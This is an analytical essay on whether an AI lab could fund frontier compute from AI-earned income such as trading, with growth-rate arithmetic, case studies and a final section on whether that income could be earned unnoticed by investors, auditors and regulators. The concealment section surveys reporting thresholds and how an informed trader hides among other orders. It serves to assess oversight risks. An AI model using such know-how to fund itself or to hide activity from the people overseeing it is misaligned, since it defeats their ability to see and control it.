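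Some people speculate that AI labs already trade for themselves. *How the AI Labs Make Profit* mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, trades internally, but it offers no evidence, and the company has not confirmed the rumours. The essay also says that labs work with trading firms, which is much more ordinary, since trading firms buy AI services as other businesses do. Anthropic is unlikely to be earning significant income from secret trading, because its accounts show that almost all its revenue comes from customers.

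### The capital that trading needs

A lab needs capital before it can earn anything from trading. If it trades $62 billion a day, it buys about $31 billion and sells about $31 billion. It would then have $31 billion invested at any time if it held each position for one day, or $155 billion if it held each for five. It could borrow three-quarters of the $155 billion and put in only $39 billion of its own, but a 25 per cent fall in the value of its positions would then lose all the money it put in. Anthropic had enough cash for this in the middle of 2026, but nearly all of it came from investors. The lab would therefore need outside money to get started, unless it began with a small account and let the profits build up.

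Successful trading firms also borrow. According to Sen, Jane Street has taken no outside capital, in the sense that outsiders own no shares in it. But *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that it was about to issue $14.6 billion of bonds in August 2026 to reorganise its debts. So even the most profitable trading firm relies on some outside investment.

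Their article is mainly about July, when Jane Street lost about $15 billion. The firm had still taken in more than $40 billion since January, more than in all of 2025. But a lab in the same position would have lost the equivalent of four and a half months of Anthropic's compute spending in one month, and its rent would still have been due. Data centre lenders count on years of steady rent, so they might value $39 billion from trading much less than the same amount from subscriptions.

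### Tests with AI models

The best-known live test, Alpha Arena, was also very short, at about 17 days. In October 2025, a startup called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, contracts that let a trader make large bets with borrowed money. By the end, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up 22 per cent and DeepSeek's V3.1 was up 5 per cent. The other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, had lost between 31 and 63 per cent. Together, the six models lost about 28 per cent of the money.

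Luck could easily explain the winner's result. If each account moves by 5 per cent on a typical day, which is plausible for cryptocurrency bets with borrowed money, chance alone would typically move it up or down by 5 × √17, or about 21 per cent, over 17 days. The best of six traders with no skill would then finish about 26 per cent ahead on average, before fees. The losses are slightly more informative, since frequent trading runs up fees that even a lucky trader has to pay.

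LiveTradeBench, an academic test published in November 2025, was longer and broader, following 21 models for 50 days as they managed simulated portfolios of US stocks and bets on future events at live prices. Models that ranked higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, did not reliably make more money. The test placed no real orders, so it could not measure how much the models' trades would have moved prices.

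Labs have since replaced all of these models, most of them several times, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026. But even short tests are useful for this question because the edge a lab needs is so large. An edge of 0.75 per cent means an average gain of about 1.5 per cent per position. If the price also moves at random by 2 per cent a day, seven independent one-day positions are enough for the average gain to be twice its standard error. With an edge of 0.1 per cent, it would take 400. If a lab's model could earn enough from trading to pay for frontier compute, the lab could therefore find out within weeks, using an account of a few thousand dollars. It would take longer to learn how much money the method could handle.

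### A bet on AI companies

People sometimes cite the hedge fund Situational Awareness as proof that AI insight can beat the market. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started it after writing an essay of the same name that predicted very rapid progress in AI. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, writes that the fund began with about $225 million, gained more than 1,000 per cent and had well over $20 billion in assets after about two years. A 1,000 per cent gain would have turned the original money into only about $2.5 billion, so most of the assets must have come from later investors and the gains on their money.

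In the third quarter of 2026 the fund lost 65 per cent after fees, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Three-quarters of its portfolio was in CoreWeave, SanDisk and IREN, which all sell things that AI data centres need. The fund had borrowed enough to hold investments worth up to four times its own capital, and when technology shares fell in July, its lenders demanded more collateral. It had to sell most of its shares to Citadel. Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, also lost money, though it said its stake was still worth more than it had paid.

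The fund's gains show that a few people correctly predicted an enormous rise in demand for computing and borrowed to bet on it. The fund was recently spending $18 million a year on Claude to help choose shares, down from $23 million at the end of October, but we can't tell from its results how much Claude's advice contributed and how much came from owning AI companies during a boom. Its losses are also poor evidence that AI trades badly, because an investor could predict companies' results perfectly and still lose everything by borrowing too much. Duprey points out that the revenue of Nebius, another data centre company, rose by 571 per cent and the profit of the chipmaker SK hynix by 632 per cent, yet their shares fell by between 27 and 51 per cent in a month.

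A lab would have an extra reason to avoid this kind of bet. If it relied on AI company shares for income, it would lose that income when investors turned against AI, which is also when raising money in other ways would be hardest.

The $18 million is more useful as a guide to what labs earn from traders now. Anthropic would need about 2,200 customers paying as much as Situational Awareness to cover its compute bill.

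### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek's cheap and capable models surprised the industry in early 2025. Liang Wenfeng founded the lab in 2023, having earlier founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund firm that uses computer models to trade mostly Chinese shares. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* says DeepSeek's money came entirely from High-Flyer's balance sheet, while The Information says it came from Liang's personal wealth. The two accounts are compatible because High-Flyer was the source of that wealth. Fortune (2026) reports that Liang refused outside money for years.

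Around 2021, before DeepSeek existed, High-Flyer also spent about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research. DeepSeek therefore began with computing power that few new labs could have afforded. Its later models were cheap to train by American standards. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, from December 2024, put the final training run at $5.6 million, assuming each chip cost $2 an hour to rent. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so the model as a whole cost much more. The half-gigawatt run priced earlier at $1.8 billion would cost about 300 times as much as V3's final run.

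High-Flyer could afford bills of that size. Catenaa, a less established news site, reports that the fund returned 56.6 per cent in 2025 and manages about $10 billion. If it managed that much at the end of the year, the gain was about $3.6 billion, most of which belonged to clients. If High-Flyer charged the traditional hedge fund fees of 2 per cent of assets and 20 per cent of profits, it would have earned about $0.9 billion before paying its own staff. That is a lot for a research lab that trains models for a few million dollars each, but it would pay for only about eight days of Anthropic's compute. High-Flyer also earned its fees by trading clients' money, so the income that freed DeepSeek from investors still depended on outsiders, who could withdraw their money.

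The arrangement ended in June 2026, when DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, of more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists expanding its computing infrastructure first among the main uses. According to The Information, DeepSeek raised the money because Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. Liang invested 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, while the technology company Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. So Liang still had money to invest, but not enough for DeepSeek's new plans.

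The terms were unusually favourable to Liang. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), relaying The Information's reporting, reports that investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, could not sell for five years and received no voting rights. The exception was a state AI fund, which invested only 1 billion yuan, 2% of the total, but did so directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and the freedom to sell.

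DeepSeek began a second round within weeks. In July it told some investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was annoyed that comments from a private investor meeting had apparently leaked, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. DeepSeek later resumed fundraising. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reports that by late October the company had raised its target twice and that analysts expected it to go public soon. In November, Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) that official company records listed Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors.

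DeepSeek's sales could not have paid for the expansion. The Information reports a net loss and revenue of about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the revenue for all of 2025. High-Flyer could not have paid for the expansion nearly as quickly as the two funding rounds did. Together they raised about $22 billion, and High-Flyer would have taken about 25 years to earn that much at its estimated fee income for 2025, which was a very good year.

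## Testing whether the income could keep up with growth

High-Flyer could pay for DeepSeek while the lab was small, but not once the lab wanted to expand quickly. The large American labs have a similar problem. At Anthropic's present earnings, a lab that bought its own data centres could expand them by 20 to 25 per cent a year without outside money, and a lab that rented them could expand by perhaps 30 to 70 per cent. But the compute bills of Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing by 200 to 300 per cent a year.

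### The self-funded growth rate

Like Alder, a lab can cover this year's bill and still be unable to pay for next year's capacity, because it has to pay before that capacity earns anything.

Suppose a lab has revenue R and keeps a share m of it as cash. Capacity that will earn one dollar a year costs k dollars, which the lab must spend a year ahead. This year's cash is mR, so it buys capacity that adds mR ÷ k to next year's revenue. Dividing by R gives:

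self-funded growth rate = m ÷ k

If the lab keeps 40 per cent of its revenue and k is 2.5, then $100 of revenue leaves $40, which buys capacity that earns another $16 a year, so the lab can grow by 16 per cent. If each gigawatt earned ten times as much, k would be 0.25 and the lab could grow by 160 per cent. Both results depend on customers buying whatever the new capacity produces at today's prices.

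Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of k. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and it was probably using about 2.5 gigawatts, so each gigawatt earned about $27 billion a year. At a cost of $44 billion a gigawatt, k is about 1.6. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* divides each lab's annualised revenue in April 2026 by its capacity and gets $21.4 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and $12–13 billion for OpenAI, which would make k about 2.1 and 3.5 respectively. These values of k may be too low, because the capacity figures are older than the revenue figures. The capacity figure for Anthropic is also an estimate by OpenAI, a competitor.

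A lab that owned its data centres would pay no rent. Anthropic's costs other than compute, excluding the donation charge, were 34 per cent of revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that running the sites costs $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt, which would take another 3 per cent. The lab would keep the remaining 63 per cent, enough to grow by 39 per cent a year.

But the lab would also have to replace its chips. The hardware for a gigawatt costs about $30 billion, so if the hardware lasts five years, the lab has to set aside $6 billion a year, or 22 per cent of revenue. That reduces m to 41 per cent and growth to 25 per cent. If the hardware lasts only three years, growth falls to 16 per cent. Because a fast-growing lab has few old chips, it could put off some of this saving and grow by about 31 per cent for a while.

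A longer wait for new capacity slows growth further. With a two-year wait, this year's cash doesn't add to revenue until the year after next, when revenue is already higher by a factor of 1 + g. The growth rate g then has to satisfy:

g × (1 + g) = m ÷ k

This reduces 25 per cent to 21 per cent, a small difference. The wait matters much more at high growth rates, and it cuts the 160 per cent in the earlier example to 86 per cent.

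### What renting changes

When a lab rents compute, its suppliers pay for construction, so k is only the rent the lab must pay before the new capacity starts to earn revenue. Its share m is also smaller, because it already pays rent on all the compute it uses. Anthropic's third-quarter profit was about $1.4 billion, excluding the donation charge, and it spent $9.9 billion on compute. That profit could pay for 14 per cent more capacity until the new capacity began to pay for itself.

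How fast the lab can grow depends on how long that takes. If it takes a year, the lab can grow by 14 per cent a year, which is slower than if it owned everything. If it takes a quarter, that becomes 14 per cent a quarter, or about 70 per cent a year. If it takes a month, capacity can grow almost fivefold in a year.

| How the lab gets its compute | m | k | Self-funded growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
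| Buys everything, never replaces chips | 0.63 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Buys everything, replaces chips after five years | 0.41 | 1.6 | 25% |
| The same, with a two-year wait | 0.41 | 1.6 | 21% |
| Rents the building, buys and replaces chips | 0.33 | 1.1 | 30% |
| Rents everything, earns after a year | 0.08 | 0.58 | 14% |
| Rents everything, earns after six months | 0.08 | 0.29 | 30% |
| Rents everything, earns after three months | 0.08 | 0.15 | 70% |

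A reasonable guess is that a frontier lab waits three to six months for new chips to bring in income. Chips that serve customers can bring in income from the first day if customers are waiting, but chips used for research, as most of Anthropic's are, bring in nothing until the lab has a better model to sell.

The row for renting only the building uses an estimate from 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, of about $2 billion per gigawatt-year for a building with power but no chips. Recent deals that include both the building and Nvidia's newest chips cost about $16 billion. Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to equip more data centres itself, still relies on suppliers' money. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

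Renting also commits a lab to payments that may continue long after the growth it expected has stopped. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

### Today's growth, a slower race and more valuable work

None of the arrangements in the table could sustain anything close to the present growth in compute spending. To quadruple its capacity every year from its own profit, Anthropic would need each batch of rented compute to start paying for itself within about five weeks. If it bought data centres and waited two years for them, each gigawatt would have to earn about 30 times what it earns now.

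Anthropic grew about that fast in the first half of 2026 while taking in more cash than it spent. It could because suppliers paid for the construction and because its revenue per dollar of compute tripled in six months. A lab can't count on that happening again, and Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter.

A slower race would make self-funding much easier. If the frontier grew by 20 per cent a year, a lab that owned its data centres could just about keep up. It could also spend less on research. Suppose every lab had agreed to halve its research computing, and Anthropic had kept its customers because no competitor was pulling ahead. Assuming research took the same share of compute in the third quarter as in the first half, Anthropic would have made about $5 billion on a compute bill of $6.3 billion. It could then have grown by 80 per cent a year, even if it paid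 a full year's rent in advance.

The race may slow without any agreement. Epoch AI points out that the top labs' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total, which can continue only while other users still have a large share. If a lab with an eighth of the world's compute quadrupled its capacity every year while the total grew 2.6 times, it would need all of it in less than five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips.

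The result would change most if AI's work were worth far more per chip. If each gigawatt earned $270 billion a year instead of $27 billion, a lab that owned its data centres could grow by about 390 per cent a year with a one-year wait, or 154 per cent with a two-year wait. The lower rate is close to the recent growth in the world's total computing power. A lab that rented could afford to multiply its capacity by 11 in a year, far more than anyone could supply.

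However, a lab probably couldn't keep all of that extra value. Other labs with similar models would cut prices, and chip makers could charge more once they saw that their customers could pay it. If the cost of a gigawatt doubled to $88 billion, growth with a two-year wait would fall from 154 to 96 per cent. The tenfold increase is also a lot to expect, since it would mean earning about $17 for every dollar of compute, compared with just over $2 in the best quarter Anthropic has reported.

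### Buying compute a year too early

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei in February 2026 why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute, given that he expected AI to match the ability of Nobel Prize winners within a few years. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached about $10 billion annualised. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could sign contracts for $1 trillion of compute a year. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Anthropic would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the technology arrived a year late.

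Anthropic's later accounts show what a much smaller mistake would cost. If it had signed contracts to quadruple its third-quarter compute and its revenue had then stayed level for a year, it would have owed about $158 billion in rent and $23 billion in other costs. With $68 billion in revenue, it would have lost about $113 billion. Its free cash flow from the first half of the year would have covered that loss for 11 days. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could have survived, though mainly on investors' money.

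This is a good reason for a profitable lab to raise money. Outside investment pays for growth and lets a lab sign large contracts without one bad forecast ruining it. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public offering in November. At the same time, it sold $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies that make chips or run data centres, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The total of $117.6 billion is slightly more than the loss in this example.

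A lab also has to consider how much its rivals are raising. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. If two labs start with equal compute, and one expands it by 25 per cent a year from its own profits while the other triples it each year with investors' help, the second will have almost six times as much as the first after two years.

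Amodei thinks a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because customers then take up chips it had meant to use for research, and a loss when it has overestimated demand. He doesn't think that labs go through a long period of losses and then become profitable for good. If he is right, Anthropic's profit in the second quarter was partly a sign that it had bought too little compute, and the expensive short-term purchases that followed fit this explanation. His view also implies that m can change quickly, so one good quarter is weak evidence of how fast a lab could grow without investors.

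In Amodei's simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The example leaves out all other costs, including staff. If those took 34 per cent of revenue, as they did at Anthropic, they would come to $51 billion and the profit would disappear.

Another of his examples shows more clearly why growth is the problem. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. That leaves $3 billion, enough to triple the training budget. But the lab wants to spend $10 billion on the next model, so it needs $7 billion from investors even though the first model was profitable.

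### Revenue forecasts

Forecasts of Anthropic's revenue have been much too low. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* cites investor presentations that projected $26 billion for 2026 and $70 billion for 2028. Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its annualised revenue was already close to the 2028 figure. It was also ahead of the tenfold growth path that Amodei had been afraid to rely on.

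Growth has since slowed, as Epoch AI warned it might when comparing the two labs' growth early in the year. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second. At 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but compute expense grew by 77 per cent.

PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation of its May funding round. Revenue would have to grow about 50 to 60 per cent a year from the third quarter's level to reach that range. A lab that owned its data centres couldn't fund that growth from its own income at present margins, but one that rented could if new capacity began to pay for itself within three or four months.

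Anthropic's signed contracts imply even slower growth. By EconoTimes' figures, the payments due in the 12 months after September are about 80 per cent higher than its annualised compute spending in the third quarter. If the remaining payments due by the end of 2030 rise steadily from there, spending will grow by only about 25 per cent a year after the first year. This is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts. But if demand were weaker than expected and Anthropic bought only what it has already committed to buy, its income might keep up.

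### Models in which AI pays for more AI

Some economic models seem to support much faster self-funding because they include AI's output going back into computing power. *GATE* (2025) describes one that Epoch AI built for the world economy. In this model, investment buys computing power and research, which allow AI to do a larger share of human work. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes into more AI.

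*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that economic growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. In the paper's model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 per cent of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would be worth a huge investment. When Potlogea and Ho allowed for investors' uncertainty and for benefits that AI developers can't capture, the best amount fell to about 15 per cent of world output.

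They don't take these numbers literally. They call the model's forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they aren't sure why actual investment is so far below the model's recommendation.

Even if the model were right, it wouldn't show that a lab could do without investors. GATE has a single planner who decides how much the whole economy invests, for the benefit of all consumers. The planner can use income from farms and car factories, while a lab can reinvest only what is left of its own revenue after costs. AI companies earned far less than $25 trillion in 2025, so nearly all of the $25 trillion would have had to come from the rest of the economy. The model is therefore stronger evidence for having had more outside investment than for AI's ability to replace it.

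In GATE, fast construction also costs more than slow construction, so k in the formula for self-funded growth rises as the lab tries to grow faster. Anthropic similarly had to pay extra for compute at short notice.

Amodei expects the size of the economy to limit the race eventually. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20 per cent a year, remarkable by past standards but far below the growth in compute. Once labs are using a large share of what the economy produces, their spending can't keep tripling. A lab that funded itself could keep up with a frontier that grew by 10 or 20 per cent a year, although by then the yearly bill could be in the trillions.

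### Whether the bill could fall

The main objection to this calculation is that a lab might not need so much more compute, because better algorithms let it do more with the same chips. In GATE, Epoch AI treats a doubling of software efficiency as equal to a doubling of computing power. According to its *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier.

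If customers paid the same price for that work, a gain of this size would raise the self-funded growth rate from 21 to about 40 per cent for a lab that owned its data centres and waited two years for new ones. But prices have been falling, and demand has grown a lot. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a rough estimate that the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold.

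Efficiency gains haven't reduced spending so far. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending about 90 times as much by the third quarter of 2026. All labs benefit from better algorithms, so a lab that used them to save money would fall behind one that used them to train a stronger model. Amodei did give one reason for restraint, that each extra dollar of research computing improves a model less than the one before. For example, raising research from 50 to 70 per cent of a lab's compute would allow only a slightly larger model.

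Following the frontier is much cheaper than leading it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A lab that accepted such a lag could spend far less, but it would also have less to sell. China's six leading AI firms, several of which release open models, earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

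A lab with a very large lead might be able to stop expanding for a while, cut its research and fund itself from its profits. AI that automated AI research could in theory produce such a lead. Potlogea and Ho mention researchers who expect AI systems to improve themselves rapidly without needing more chips. For now, though, automation seems to be adding to research costs. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

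Labs' leads so far have also been too short for this plan. Labs usually have to order compute at least a year ahead, so a lab with a lead of six or seven months would lose that lead before the compute it bought with the profits was running.

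## Judging whether the income could be earned unnoticed

A lab might earn a few million dollars a day for years without outsiders working out that the money came from AI. But frontier compute costs far more than that. Anthropic's compute expense averaged about $107 million a day in the third quarter, and if a lab earned and spent that much, its customers, banks, trading partners and suppliers would each see part of it. Its leaders could hide how much of the income came from AI, and what they meant to do with it, much more easily than the income itself.

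### Four things outsiders might miss

Outsiders may not know that the income exists, how large it is, that AI earns it, or what it is for. Suppose Alder, the invented lab, owns a translation company that makes $5 million a year with AI doing all the work. Customers know the company exists and the tax authority knows its profit, but they may not know that AI does the translating. Alder's accountant knows all of this but may not know that the founders are saving for a training run their investors refused to fund.

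Investors have most reason to care about the amount and the purpose. A dollar earned by human translators buys the same chips as a dollar earned by AI, so an investor who can see the total can judge whether the founders still need outside money. Governments and rival labs have more reason to care whether AI earned it, because that indicates how capable the AI is.

| Observer | Sees that money is coming in | Sees how much | Knows that AI earns it | Knows what it is for |
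|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Yes | Their own payments | Sometimes | No |
| Marketplaces | Yes | All sales on their own site | Sometimes | No |
| Exchanges and brokers | Yes | Trades they handle | Rarely | No |
| Banks | Yes | What passes through their accounts | Rarely | Partly, from outgoing payments |
| Tax authorities | Yes | The yearly total | Rarely | Partly, from the expenses claimed |
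| Auditors | Yes | The total, in detail | Usually | Partly |
| Shareholders of a listed company | Yes | The total, some weeks late | In broad terms | In broad terms |
| Staff | Yes | Depends on the job | Usually | Depends on the job |

### Who sees the money come in

Customers have to know about a service to buy it, but each of them sees very little of the seller's total income. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic had about 40 million smaller customers, who together provided 26 per cent of its revenue over twelve months. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than a tenth.

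A marketplace has a record of every sale its sellers make there and can compare accounts that behave alike. American payment platforms must also report to the tax authority any seller who receives more than $20,000 in over 200 transactions in a year.

Banks must generally identify the people who own at least a quarter of a company that opens an account. They report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the US Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN. These reports are confidential. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in its 2023 financial year, so a report doesn't guarantee an investigation. A profitable company that pays its taxes may not give its bank any reason to file one.

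Tax authorities see a company's whole income, including profits from trading. They keep this information confidential, and an American company's tax return has no question about whether a person or an AI did the work.

Auditors are best placed to track the money. They can ask banks to confirm balances directly, check sales against payments and ask who owns a company that does business with the lab. If they find illegal conduct at a listed company and the board doesn't deal with it, they may have to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. American law does not generally require a private company to have an audit, but its lenders and investors often do.

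A company's finances can leak through its investors before it publishes anything. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Smalera (2026) pieced together Anthropic's finances in June, when its draft prospectus was still confidential. The Wall Street Journal had already used figures that Anthropic shared with investors to report first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion, close to the $4.7 billion that the published accounts later implied. Investment funds that hold shares in private companies also have to value them in their own reports. Cape Fear Advisors found one fund with $134 million of exposure to Anthropic, about 18 per cent of the fund's assets.

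A lab that replaced outside investment with AI-generated income would lose some of the people best placed to notice that income. If it had started with investors, though, they would still own their shares and could still ask for accounts.

Staff can know all four things, and someone who assigns chips to projects may understand the purpose better than an auditor does. If the conduct breaks securities law, staff also have a financial incentive to report it, because the SEC can award whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. But a lab that earns money lawfully and saves it for an unpopular project may not be breaking any securities rule, which would leave staff with nothing illegal to report.

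### What traders and companies must report in the United States

The SEC's rules set fairly low thresholds for trading.

| Filing | Who files it | What triggers it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13H | Anyone who controls large trades in listed shares and options | 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | No |
| Form 13F | Fund managers, and companies that invest their own money | $100 million of US-listed shares and similar securities | Yes, within 45 days of the end of each quarter |
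| Schedule 13D or 13G | Owners of a large stake in a listed company | More than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares | Yes |
| Form 10-K | Listed companies | The end of each financial year | Yes, with audited accounts |
| Form 8-K | Listed companies | Major events, including important contracts outside ordinary business | Yes, usually within four business days |
| Form D | Private companies that sell shares under the most common exemption | The first sale | Yes, within 15 days |

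A trader with the 0.1 per cent edge considered earlier would do best by trading about $1.1 billion a day, 55 times the daily threshold for Form 13H. A trader making enough to pay for frontier compute would be thousands of times over it. The rule counts trades by all the companies that one person or firm controls, and the SEC can request the records that brokers keep under the trader's identification number.

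The SEC learns from registration who is trading, but the public doesn't. Form 13F is public, but it covers only what a manager holds at the end of a quarter, so it can miss most of the activity of a firm that buys and sells within a day. It also leaves out most futures, currencies and cryptocurrency. The American futures regulator collects its own reports on large positions, and other countries have their own rules.

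Listed companies have to reveal much more about their total income. They must also say when one customer provides at least 10 per cent of revenue, although they don't always have to name the customer. Their warnings to investors can also reveal what AI does inside the company. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its November amendment that it might soon meet its own definition of AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) explains that this means AI helping the company make as much progress in one year as would take two at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic said it had not found that any existing model met this standard.

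Private companies can avoid most of these duties. A company usually has to start reporting to the SEC once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who don't count as wealthy or professional investors. A lab owned by a few founders would stay below both shareholder limits however much it earned.

### How an informed trader hides among other orders

Trading may seem the easiest income to hide, since the other party doesn't know who they are trading with. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), by the economist Albert Kyle, shows how far that anonymity helps.

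In Kyle's model, one trader knows what a share is worth. Other people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Market makers set the price after seeing the total of all orders, but they can't tell who placed each one. They know that someone may be better informed, so they raise the price when buy orders exceed sell orders.

Suppose the price starts at p₀ and rises by λ for each share that people buy on balance. The other traders' orders cancel out on average. If the share is really worth v and the informed trader buys x shares, the expected profit is:

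x × (v − p₀ − λx)

This is highest when x = (v − p₀) ÷ 2λ. The market makers choose λ so that the price is their best estimate of the share's value. If s is the standard deviation of the real value around the starting price, and n is the standard deviation of the other traders' net order, then:

λ = s ÷ 2n

average profit = n × s ÷ 2

For example, if a share costs $100, s is $2 and n is 100,000 shares, then each 1,000 shares moves the price by one cent. If the share is really worth $102, the informed trader buys 100,000 shares, which pushes the price to $101 on average and leaves an expected profit of $100,000. Buying 200,000 shares would push the price to $102 on average and leave no expected profit. Buying 300,000 would lose $300,000 on average.

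The informed trader's typical order is therefore about as large as everyone else's net order. To make ten times as much from the same kind of knowledge, a trader needs ten times as many other orders to hide among, and a cleverer AI can't supply them. Using many accounts wouldn't help in this model, because the market makers respond to the total and don't know who is trading. Kyle also let the trader spread the orders over many rounds. This can double the average profit, but by the end the price reflects everything the trader knew.

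Anthropic's yearly compute bill of $39 billion is about $155 million per trading day. According to the formula, if a lab's AI knew in advance how every American share would move that day, typically by about 2 per cent, it would earn 1 per cent of the other traders' net orders. To cover the compute bill, those orders would have to total about $15.5 billion a day, added up over all shares. If the AI could foresee only a tenth of the usual movement, they would have to total $155 billion a day, or about 15 per cent of everything traded.

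In real markets, though, market makers sometimes learn who is trading, and the informed trader may have competitors with the same information. Both would make hiding harder. But some markets attract unusually many small traders, and a firm can make a lot of money there before anyone asks questions.

### Jane Street in India

India's stock index options are one such market. Jane Street made 365 billion rupees in India from January 2023 to March 2025, according to an order by the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Fortune (2025) gives the amount as $4.3 billion.

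SEBI began its inquiry because of a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused Millennium, a hedge fund company, of using its confidential trading strategies. A hearing in April 2024 revealed that a "secret" strategy concerned India, and SEBI read the press reports. The exchange had records of the trades all along, but the profits had been building up for more than a year before the regulator examined them.

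The inquiry was also slow. In July 2024 SEBI asked the exchange to look into the trades, and it received the report in November. In December it noticed that a few firms kept taking by far the largest risks on days when options expired. The exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025, and SEBI decided in May that the firm was still taking very large positions. On 3 July SEBI barred Jane Street from the market and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million), about 13 per cent of the total profit.

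SEBI accuses the firm of moving the prices of bank shares to profit from much larger positions in options on a bank index. On 17 January 2024, one of the days it examined, people traded 353 times as much in the options as in the shares, after adjusting for how strongly the options respond to share prices. About 1.6 million traders took part in the options market, but only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares. In Kyle's terms, n was very large in the options market.

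Jane Street denies manipulating prices. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm deposited the money but had not resumed trading in India by October. Jane Street told the appeal tribunal that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of its trades. It also argues that the exchange's own surveillance reports found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). In early October the tribunal was still hearing arguments over which documents SEBI had to share (Business Standard, *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty*, 2026).

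Whoever wins, the case shows that a regulator can have the data and still miss a very profitable trader. SEBI stresses that profits alone are "certainly not an indication of any illegality", so a firm that traded lawfully might have attracted even less attention. Jane Street also did not hide its identity, and SEBI first linked its companies through the janestreet.com addresses they had given when opening accounts.

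But $4.3 billion over 27 months is only about $5.2 million a day, or 5 per cent of what Anthropic spends on compute. The ban came about 15 months after the first press reports, and labs order compute roughly that far ahead. A lab with the same profits and an equally slow regulator could have lost the income before much of the compute it ordered had arrived.

### The Bybit theft and the sums in days of compute

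On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest theft of its kind. Anyone could watch the money move, because cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger. An independent investigator known as ZachXBT linked the theft to North Korean hackers the same day, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea on 26 February.

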